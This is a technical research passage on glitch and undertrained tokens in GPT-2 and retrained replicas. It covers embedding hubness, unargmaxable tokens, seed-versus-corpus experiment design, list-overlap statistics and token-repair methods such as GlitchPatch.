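Rumbelow and Watkins also looked up the nearest neighbours of " newcom", "senal" and "slaught" in the three models whose embeddings they had. The lists were full of glitch tokens, but they later found similar lists for almost any token. A commenter recognised this as hubness, the tendency of a few points in high-dimensional data to be among the nearest neighbours of many others.

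Hubness is measured with *N<sub>k</sub>*(*x*), the number of points that have *x* among their *k* nearest neighbours. Every point has *k* nearest neighbours, so the average of *N<sub>k</sub>* is exactly *k*, and a hub is a point whose count is far higher. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) explain the usual cause in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*. As the number of dimensions grows, the distances between random points become more alike. In their example with 300 dimensions, most distances are around 25 and none is below 20. A point slightly closer to the centroid than the rest is then slightly closer to nearly every other point, which is enough to make it the nearest neighbour of many.

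We can apply this to GPT-2. Suppose that a typical token lies at distance *R* from the centroid, an untrained token lies at distance *ρ*, and their directions from the centroid are unrelated. The distances are then about

$$d(\text{typical, typical}) \approx \sqrt{2}\,R, \qquad d(\text{typical, untrained}) \approx \sqrt{R^2 + \rho^2}$$

With the distances that Rumbelow and Watkins published, this gives:

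| Model | Between two typical tokens | Between a typical and an untrained token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.80 | 3.72 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.60 | 3.80 |

In GPT-J and GPT-2 small, untrained tokens are closer to typical tokens than typical tokens are to each other. In GPT-2 XL, they are farther away. An untrained token can therefore be a hub in one model and far from nearly every other token in another, even when both models have the same vocabulary and training text.

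This affects the k-means search that first turned up " SolidGoldMagikarp". Suppose a cluster's centre lies at distance *r* from the centroid. A typical member of the cluster is about √(*R*² − *r*²) from the centre, and an untrained token is about √(*r*² + *ρ*²) from it. The untrained token is closer if

$$r^2 < \frac{R^2 - \rho^2}{2}$$

This holds in GPT-J for every cluster whose centre is within 0.71 of the centroid, and in GPT-2 small for every cluster whose centre is within 2.14. It never holds in GPT-2 XL, because *ρ* is greater than *R*. Someone who ran the same search only on GPT-2 XL would probably not have noticed these tokens.

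The neighbour lists for " newcom" used cosine similarity, which leads to the same result in GPT-J. *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023) found that GPT-J's embeddings have a length of about 2 and that their centroid is 1.718 from the origin. A token at the centroid would then have a cosine similarity of about 1.718/2 = 0.86 with a typical token, while two typical tokens would have a similarity of only about 0.86², or 0.74.

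mwatkins took the two distances as a sign of unusual structure and described the embeddings as lying where two spherical shells meet, one around the origin and one around the centroid. Commenters pointed out that any random cloud of points in high dimensions looks like this if its centre is away from the origin. The numbers agree with them, since √(1.718² + 1²) is 1.99, almost exactly the observed length.

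The centroid's distance from the origin is more surprising. The embeddings of GPT-J's untrained tokens are only 0.06 from the centroid, but they would be about 1.72 from it if they had stayed close to zero, which was the simplest explanation for these tokens. Something must have shifted all the embeddings together, including those that got no training of their own. A bias vector added to every embedding would do this.

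Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, but not in GPT-2. They counted a token as a hub if its output embedding was one of the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. The top hubs were mostly junk, such as control characters and the placeholder "madeupword0000" in Meta's OPT, but in OLMo they were word fragments such as "taxp" and "glimp". How often a token appeared among the nearest neighbours of others did not correlate with its frequency, so it is a poor indicator of undertraining. Three of the models had hubs even though their distances were not concentrated in the usual way, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

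Nielsen and colleagues found quite different hubs when they counted how often a model ranked each token among its ten most probable continuations. These hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma, and their counts did follow their frequency in the text. Nielsen and colleagues also proved that concentrated distances don't affect a model's probabilities unless the model gives all tokens nearly equal probability. Hubness can therefore explain why glitch tokens fill lists of neighbours, but it doesn't explain why a model fails to repeat them.

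### Are some tokens impossible to produce?

The convex-hull argument from the section on detection does predict failures. A token whose row *u*<sub>0</sub> lies inside the cloud formed by the others (their convex hull) can never have the highest logit, because its logit is a weighted average of theirs, with weights *a<sub>j</sub>*. That proof leaves out biases. If the model adds a bias *b<sub>i</sub>* to each logit, the result becomes

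$$z_0 = h \cdot u_0 + b_0 = \sum_j a_j z_j + \Big(b_0 - \sum_j a_j b_j\Big)$$

In a model with a separate output bias, the token can still rank first if its own bias is high enough. GPT-2 has no such bias, so the original proof that the token can't rank first applies. The proof matters only when the model always picks the most probable token, because random sampling can still produce a token that never ranks first.

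Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, tested whether this happens in real models. Their quick method looks for a hidden state that puts a given token *t* first:

1. Start with the token's own row as the hidden state, *h* = *u<sub>t</sub>*.
2. Find the token *w* with the highest logit. If it is *t*, stop.
3. Otherwise reflect *h* across the boundary where *t* and *w* have equal logits, and go back to step 2.

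Without biases, the reflection is

$$h \leftarrow h - 2\,\frac{h \cdot (u_t - u_w)}{|u_t - u_w|^2}\,(u_t - u_w)$$

Each step of the quick method changes the hidden state so that *t*, the token being tested, leads *w* by as much as it had trailed. If the quick method hasn't succeeded after 2,500 steps, a slower method determines exactly whether a suitable hidden state exists. For the released GPT-2, the quick method found one for every token, in fewer than 1.2 steps on average. So no GPT-2 token was impossible to produce, including " SolidGoldMagikarp".

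This is not surprising for a model with 768 dimensions. An earlier study found impossible tokens in small language models, but the effect began to fade at 200 dimensions. Grivas and colleagues expected no impossible tokens beyond about 30 dimensions for 10,000 tokens with random output embeddings. But they found some in 13 of 143 translation models, mostly rare and noisy tokens.

A token can pass this test even though the model never produces it. In the three-token example from the section on training, the absent token C ends up at (−0.42, 0). If the hidden state were (−1, 0), C would have the highest logit, at 0.42 against −0.21 for both A and B. But the hidden states in the example are always (2, 1) or (2, −1), and training pushed C away from them. Grivas and colleagues allowed any hidden state whose coordinates were between −100 and 100. GPT-2 can reach far fewer, since its final LayerNorm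 fixes the size of the vector before rescaling it.

The random starting values, or seed, also made a difference in the translation models. For three Chinese-to-English models that differed only in their seed, the slower method had to check 8, 3 and 366 tokens. All of these tokens could reach first place, but the seed had a large effect on how easily a token could do so.

### Does GPT-2 learn to ignore some tokens?

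Lao Mein, who surveyed the rare tokens in OpenWebText, argues that frequency is only part of the explanation. On this view, GPT-2 learns to ignore a token if it usually tells the model little about what comes next. Write *c* for the surrounding text, *t* for the token and *y* for the next token. The condition is then roughly

$$p(y \mid c, t) \approx p(y \mid c)$$

Lao Mein's example is 天狗, the kanji for "tengu", a creature of Japanese folklore. A model loses little by skipping these characters in an English article that already uses the word "tengu". But a model that has learned to skip them must guess what the question "What is 天狗?" is about.

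The best evidence for this is that some common tokens also glitch. The token ".[" is in nearly every OpenWebText archive, so it can hardly be undertrained. But punctuation inside quotation marks is also hard to recognise as something to repeat. Rumbelow and Watkins's list of merely confused tokens includes similar ones, such as "}," and "],".

The token "ⓘ" (45563) occurs in 27 archives, mostly in long lists of places where minerals have been found. When Lao Mein asked GPT-2 what it meant, the model gave a vague answer about geology or went back to listing surveys. The token dominated the output instead of being ignored. Lao Mein suggests that this happens when a token occurs among ordinary words but only in one unusual setting, as "ertodd" does in cryptocurrency spam. By contrast, " practition" is in 13 archives and has no topic of its own. The comparison suggests that context matters, though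 the number of archives is a poor guide to how often "ⓘ" occurs in each one.

Lao Mein extends the idea to tokens that never appear in training, but the idea is much weaker there. A model can't learn from examples to ignore a token it has never seen. It might happen to ignore the token anyway, but this would need a separate explanation, such as the position of the token's embedding. The evidence consists of sample outputs. Lao Mein had not yet measured how much attention GPT-2 pays to these tokens, or compared its predictions with and without them.

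One suggestion in the discussion under *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* is that ignoring such tokens may even help a model learn from messy text. If Lao Mein is right about tokens that do occur in training, a token could appear equally often in two replicas' training data and the replicas could still treat it differently. For example, " petertodd" might appear mainly in spam in one dataset and in technical discussions in the other.

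### What to expect from a retrained GPT-2

The table assumes a replica with tied embeddings and no instruction training.

| Finding | Depends mainly on | Likely in a replica? |
|---|---|---|
| Training pushes absent tokens in a shared direction | tied embeddings and softmax | yes |
| The 13 byte tokens that UTF-8 never uses are untrained | vocabulary | yes, if the text is properly encoded |
| Fragments such as " TheNitrome" are undertrained | vocabulary | yes, in most English corpora |
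| " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a glitch token | corpus | only if the name is rare in it |
| Untrained tokens lie near the centroid | optimiser and other training settings | unpredictable |
| The model replaces a token with "distribute" | base model and instruction training | no |
| The model keeps writing " newcom" | GPT-3's embeddings or instruction training | no |
| The model insults the user | instruction training | no |

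Merge fragments are the easiest glitch tokens to predict because, as *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* points out, their token numbers alone can be enough to identify them. But whether a model handles them well also depends on how much text it was trained on. Lao Mein expects much larger models, such as GPT-4, to handle these fragments because misspellings and stray line breaks provide enough examples. A FineWeb replica trained on 10 billion tokens sees fewer examples than GPT-2 probably did, so the fragments should be at least as troublesome for it.

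Published lists of complete strings are much less likely to carry over, and so are measurements of the embeddings. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tested whether the embeddings around each token form a smooth surface with a consistent number of dimensions. The tokens that failed differed significantly between models, even those with identical vocabularies, which the paper attributes to differences in training. These tokens are not necessarily undertrained. In GPT-2, they are tokens that can appear only at the beginning of a word. But the result is further evidence that two models with the same vocabulary can have different embedding geometries.

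## How can a researcher check a token-level finding on another GPT-2?

The most reliable check is to train several copies of GPT-2, with different random seeds, on each of two corpora and see whether the finding varies more between corpora than between copies trained on the same one. With only one replica, a researcher can't tell whether a token that glitches in OpenAI's model but not in the replica does so because of the training text or the random seed.

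### What a different seed changes

Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect of the seed alone. They ran Stanford's five copies of each size on 100 million tokens of the Pile and recorded how strongly every neuron responded to each token. For each neuron in one copy, they found the best-correlated neuron in each of the other four, then subtracted the best correlation obtained after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. They called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation averaged more than 0.5 across the four comparisons. In the medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.2% in the small model.

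The most common kind of universal neuron responds to one word or part of a word, so models trained from different seeds learn some similar neurons for individual common tokens.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five small copies through training, using 5 million tokens of text. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. At 300,000 steps, the share is 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cut-off of 0.6.

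Neither study tests a change of corpus, because all the copies trained on OpenWebText. Gurnee and colleagues varied the seed because it was presumably the smallest possible change, and they wanted a rough upper limit on how similar models could be after larger changes. Neither study looks at rare tokens, and the method is unsuited to them. At its OpenWebText rate, " practition" would occur an average of 0.14 times in 100 million tokens, so most samples of that size wouldn't contain it.

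The closest evidence on seeds and rare tokens comes from Pythia. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of models trained from five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Before training, the copies agreed because they gave nearly equal probability to every token. Their predictions became even more similar as they learned how frequent each token is, then diverged as they started to use context. By the end of training, the copies agreed fairly well where the correct next token was common, but where it was infrequent they agreed less than they had at the start.

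This suggests that two copies of GPT-2 could treat the same rare token quite differently. But the test used only 4,662 tokens of text, so it is very unlikely to have included tokens as rare as " practition". It also measured predictions of a rare token, whereas a glitch test puts the token in the prompt.

Results from a few seeds can also mislead. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues extended Pythia to ten seeds at each of the same five sizes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and they were the only runs with loss spikes. A random sample of three of those ten runs would include at least one outlier 53% of the time.

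The same caution applies to the Stanford copies. Stanford CRFM fixed crashes in its training runs by doing part of the attention calculation at higher numerical precision, but the logs of some finished runs still showed signs of lasting numerical problems. If one copy behaves unlike the other four, researchers should check its log before drawing conclusions about tokens.

### What the existing models can already show

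A researcher can run a first test without training a model by comparing the five Stanford copies with OpenAI's GPT-2 small on " SolidGoldMagikarp", as proposed earlier. Even if only OpenAI's model can repeat the token, the result could be due to chance. If the six models were interchangeable and exactly one succeeded, it would be OpenAI's one time in six.

The same pattern in the medium models would reduce the probability of such a coincidence to 1 in 36. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* lists the five medium copies as Arwen, Beren, Celebrimbor, Durin and Eowyn. The test still couldn't rule out differences in OpenAI's undisclosed training settings.

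Stanford CRFM also saved 610 checkpoints of each model, which can be compared with shorter runs. At the batch size assumed earlier, a checkpoint at about 19,000 steps has been trained on 10 billion tokens, as many as a typical FineWeb replica. It isn't quite equivalent to a finished short run, because its learning rate has not yet fallen to its final value, but it is a fairer comparison than the finished model, which was trained on about 21 times as many tokens.

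### A design that separates the corpus from chance

Several groups have trained models on many corpora with more than one seed. The largest effort here is *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes and with three seeds each. One corpus is a version of a large web collection without Reddit. The models could show whether removing Reddit creates undertrained tokens, but they can't settle anything about " SolidGoldMagikarp" because they don't use GPT-2's vocabulary. At every size except the largest, the second and third seeds stop after a quarter of the training, so their tokens get about a quarter of the exposures.

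For GPT-2, a suitable experiment would go as follows:

1. Draw one sample of 9 billion tokens from OpenWebText and one of the same size from FineWeb, and count every token in both.
2. Train five models on each sample for one pass, changing only the seed.
3. Keep the vocabulary, tied embeddings, optimiser settings, weight decay and handling of documents the same in all ten runs.
4. Rank all tokens by cosine distance from the reference rows, and run the repetition prompts on the whole vocabulary.
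5. Compare the ten models' ranks and confirmed tokens with the counts from step 1.

At the price Willison reported for llm.c, the ten runs would cost about $200.

The samples should be the same size because a fixed number of training steps doesn't guarantee equal repetition. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) trained five models per corpus for 30,000 steps each, which was 6.8 passes over the Python corpus but only 0.35 over the assembly corpus. Repeating a smaller sample leaves more rare tokens unseen.

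The same paper also shows how easily runs with different seeds can differ in more than the seed. The first of its five runs had no marker between documents, while the other four did. In a GPT-2 replica, that difference alone would leave the end-of-text token untrained in one copy and well trained in the rest.

The seed normally controls both the starting values and the order of the text. *Signal and Noise* (2025) separates the two, with ten runs that differ only in their starting values and ten that differ only in the order of the text. Order may matter for a token with five exposures, because if all five come early, the token's row can drift away again during the rest of the run. If a program also draws new documents for every seed, the number of exposures varies between copies too.

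A researcher should compare ranks only among rare tokens, for example those with fewer than 100 exposures in either sample, because a correlation over the whole vocabulary would mostly reflect common tokens. Ranks are also safer than raw distances, which can change with the size of the component that all embeddings share.

The results for a single token could then fall into one of these patterns:

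| Exposures | Copies that fail, corpus A | Copies that fail, corpus B | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| rare in A, common in B | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | exposure |
| rare in both | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | rare in most text, like a merge fragment |
| equally rare in both | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | seed |
| equally common in both | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | contexts in which the token appears |
| common in both | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | the prompt, or a token that is hard to copy |

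If five of the ten copies fail on a token for reasons unrelated to the corpus, the chance that all five were trained on the same corpus is 2 in 252, or 0.8%. This pattern is therefore convincing evidence of a corpus effect for a token chosen in advance. In a search through all 50,257 tokens, some could show the pattern by accident, so the researcher should use the exposure counts to choose which tokens to check beforehand.

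Even a perfect match between exposures and failures would leave some doubt about the cause, because a corpus that lacks a Reddit username also lacks much of the text around it. Editing the corpus would be a more direct test. A researcher could take tokens absent from both samples, randomly assign them to groups, and insert each token into ordinary sentences 10, 100 or 1,000 times, depending on its group. Repeating this in a short training run and a long one would also show whether a token needs a certain number of exposures or a certain share of the text.

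Small experiments of this kind take little compute. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) trained GPT-2 from scratch on 50 corpus variants, most of them with made-up words added, using GPT-2's own tokenizer and three runs per variant. All 150 runs took about 75 hours on one graphics card. The paper measured next-token accuracy, but a repetition test would also work on such models if they can copy ordinary words.

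### How much overlap to expect

Land and Bartolo confirmed 49 undertrained tokens in GPT-2 Medium and 200 in GPT-J. If these were random picks from the vocabulary, the expected number in common would be

$$\frac{49 \times 200}{50{,}257} \approx 0.2$$

Two such lists would have at least one token in common about 18% of the time, and three or more only about 0.1% of the time. This is a weak standard that almost any real overlap would beat, because both real lists come from shortlists of 999 tokens with unusual embeddings. If the two shortlists were identical and the confirmed tokens were random picks from them, the expected overlap would be 49 × 200 / 999, or about 10.

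The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared tokens divided by the number in either list:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the two lists shared 40 tokens. The index would be only 40 / (49 + 200 − 40), or 0.19, even though 82% of GPT-2 Medium's tokens would also be on GPT-J's list. The index could not exceed 49/200, or 0.245, because the lists differ so much in length. A report should therefore also give the shared fraction of each list. Another option is to compare lists of equal length, such as the 200 tokens with the lowest probabilities in each model.

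Two copies trained on the same corpus won't have identical lists either. Suppose that a group of borderline tokens each fail in any given copy with probability *q*, independently of the other copies. A token then fails in both copies with probability *q*² and in at least one with probability 2*q* − *q*², so the index is about

$$J \approx \frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2 - q}$$

For *q* = 0.8, this is only 0.67. The 1% threshold makes such disagreements likely, since a token can reach a probability of 0.9% in one copy and 1.1% in another. Comparing the probabilities themselves avoids this problem.

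The overlap between seeds is therefore the right baseline for the overlap between corpora. Suppose every model has 50 confirmed tokens, two copies trained on the same corpus with different seeds share 40, and two trained on different corpora share 30. The index falls from 0.67 to 0.43. Someone with only one model per corpus would see that 20 of each model's tokens aren't shared and might blame the corpus for all of them, although a change of seed alone accounts for 10.

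To test whether such a gap could be accidental, a researcher can take the average index for pairs from the same corpus and subtract the average for pairs from different corpora, then recalculate the difference for every possible split of the ten models into two sets of five. There are 126 splits, so if the true one gives the largest difference, the p-value is 1/126, or 0.8%. Three seeds per corpus allow only 10 splits, so the p-value can't be below 10%, but four allow 35, which is enough to get below 5%. An ordinary t-test on the pairs would overstate the evidence because each model appears in nine pairs.

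### Counting, excluding or repairing tokens

Most people with a GPT-2 replica won't train ten models, but they can use their own corpus to work out how often each token appeared in training. Those counts are a better guide than any published list of glitch tokens.

The next step is to report results with and without the undertrained tokens. Leaving out 200 tokens removes only 0.4% of the vocabulary, so an average over all tokens will usually barely change, but a list of nearest neighbours or extreme values could change completely. It's best to choose the exposure threshold before looking at the results. A comparison of two replicas should exclude from both any token that is undertrained in either, so that the results cover the same tokens.

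Someone who wants to use the replica may prefer to repair its glitch tokens. The simplest idea is to delete the merge rule that creates a glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves the text in smaller pieces. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.8-27B. It repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones, so both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. The normal tokens broke because longer tokens need the same merges. Without "rastructure", the tokenizer can't build "Infrastructure". In GPT-2, deleting the merge for " TheNitrome" would likewise remove " TheNitromeFan".

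GlitchPatch, which Tang and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids this by local retokenization. The tokenizer runs as usual, and a separate program then replaces each known glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. "Infrastructure" stays a single token because the program replaces "rastructure" only where it appears in the tokenizer's final output.

To choose a replacement, GlitchPatch lists sequences of normal tokens that spell the string, ranks them with a cheap score and tests up to eight of them fully. Any sequence that fails one of three basic checks is out. The others get a score based on twelve prompts about repeating, spelling and measuring the string:

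$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

Here *N*<sub>fix</sub> is the number of failed prompts that now succeed, *N*<sub>reg</sub> is the number of successful prompts that now fail, *m*<sub>+</sub> is the number that succeeded with the original token, and Δ is the number of added tokens. The best sequence must score above 0.05 and then pass four more prompts.

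Suppose a token succeeds on four prompts, and a three-token replacement repairs six of the other eight. The score is 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495. If the replacement also breaks one of the four original successes, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the score to −0.005, and GlitchPatch rejects the replacement.

Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with three repairs that work inside the model. The table shows averages over ten models.

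| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | internal activations | 25% | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | embeddings of glitch tokens | 58% | none |
| GlitchCleaner | small trained add-on | 71% | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | input tokens | 85% | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because it never replaces them. It also helped on tasks that were not used to choose the replacements. When five of the models had to copy a whole sentence containing a glitch token, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 65.7%. GlitchPatch cannot fix some tokens, including single bytes, which have no smaller pieces. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens had no alternative spelling.

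These figures may not carry over to GPT-2, since none of the ten models uses GPT-2's vocabulary. They also depend on Tang and colleagues' broad definition of a glitch token, since smaller pieces make spelling easier whether or not a token is undertrained. When they counted only failures to repeat a token, GlitchPatch still repaired 82%.

A GPT-2 replica without instruction training would probably fail most of the spelling and counting prompts on ordinary words too, leaving few normal tokens to build replacements from. A version for GPT-2 would therefore have to rely on repetition alone. It should also undo more than the last merge when looking for pieces, because undoing only the last merge of " SolidGoldMagikarp" leaves "GoldMagikarp", which is itself among the odd tokens in GPT-J.

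Researchers should judge the repaired replica by the text it generates. GlitchPatch doesn't change the output embeddings, so the original token may remain as improbable as before even when the model correctly produces the string from smaller tokens. Land and Bartolo's test measures only that token's probability, so it could miss a successful repair. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, so when GlitchEdit changes how the model processes a token, it also changes how likely the model is to predict that token.

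Tang and colleagues advise rebuilding the table of replacements whenever the weights change, so each seed needs its own. Anyone studying the glitch should record the original behaviour before applying the replacements, because a repaired model no longer receives the glitch token.

### The cost of a new tokenizer

Building a new vocabulary from the replica's own corpus removes most of the mismatch that produces undertrained tokens. Merge fragments would remain, as they did in Pythia.

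The way the new vocabulary is built matters too. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) trained two tied models of about a billion parameters whose vocabularies shared their first 90%. One vocabulary used its last 10% for more word pieces, and the other used it for common phrases such as "in the morning". To look for undertrained tokens, they added dummy tokens that never occurred in the text and used their embedding rows as a reference. The vocabulary with phrases had far fewer tokens close to these rows, though the researchers didn't confirm the tokens by prompting. Anyone planning a GPT-2 replica could add dummy tokens in the same way.

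A finished model can also switch tokenizers, but it needs further training. Rana and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B a new vocabulary, keeping the embeddings of tokens that were in both the old and new vocabularies. Every other token started with the average embedding of the pieces the old tokenizer split it into. They then trained only the embeddings and the output layer on 40 billion tokens, about four times as many as in the whole training run of a typical FineWeb replica. The average score on four English tests stayed at 0.34, although one fell from 0.32 to 0.29.

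For research on GPT-2's tokens, the greater drawback of a different tokenizer is that the models can no longer be compared token by token. Token 43453 would stand for some other string, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" would probably be split into several tokens. Strings in both vocabularies remain comparable to a degree. *TokSuite* (2025) covers fourteen models with different tokenizers, all trained on about 100 billion tokens from a shared initialisation based on a combined vocabulary. But the token for a shared string can still appear at very different frequencies in two such models' training, even when both train on the same text. For example, if only one vocabulary has a token for "karp", the token "arp" will appear far less often in that model's training.
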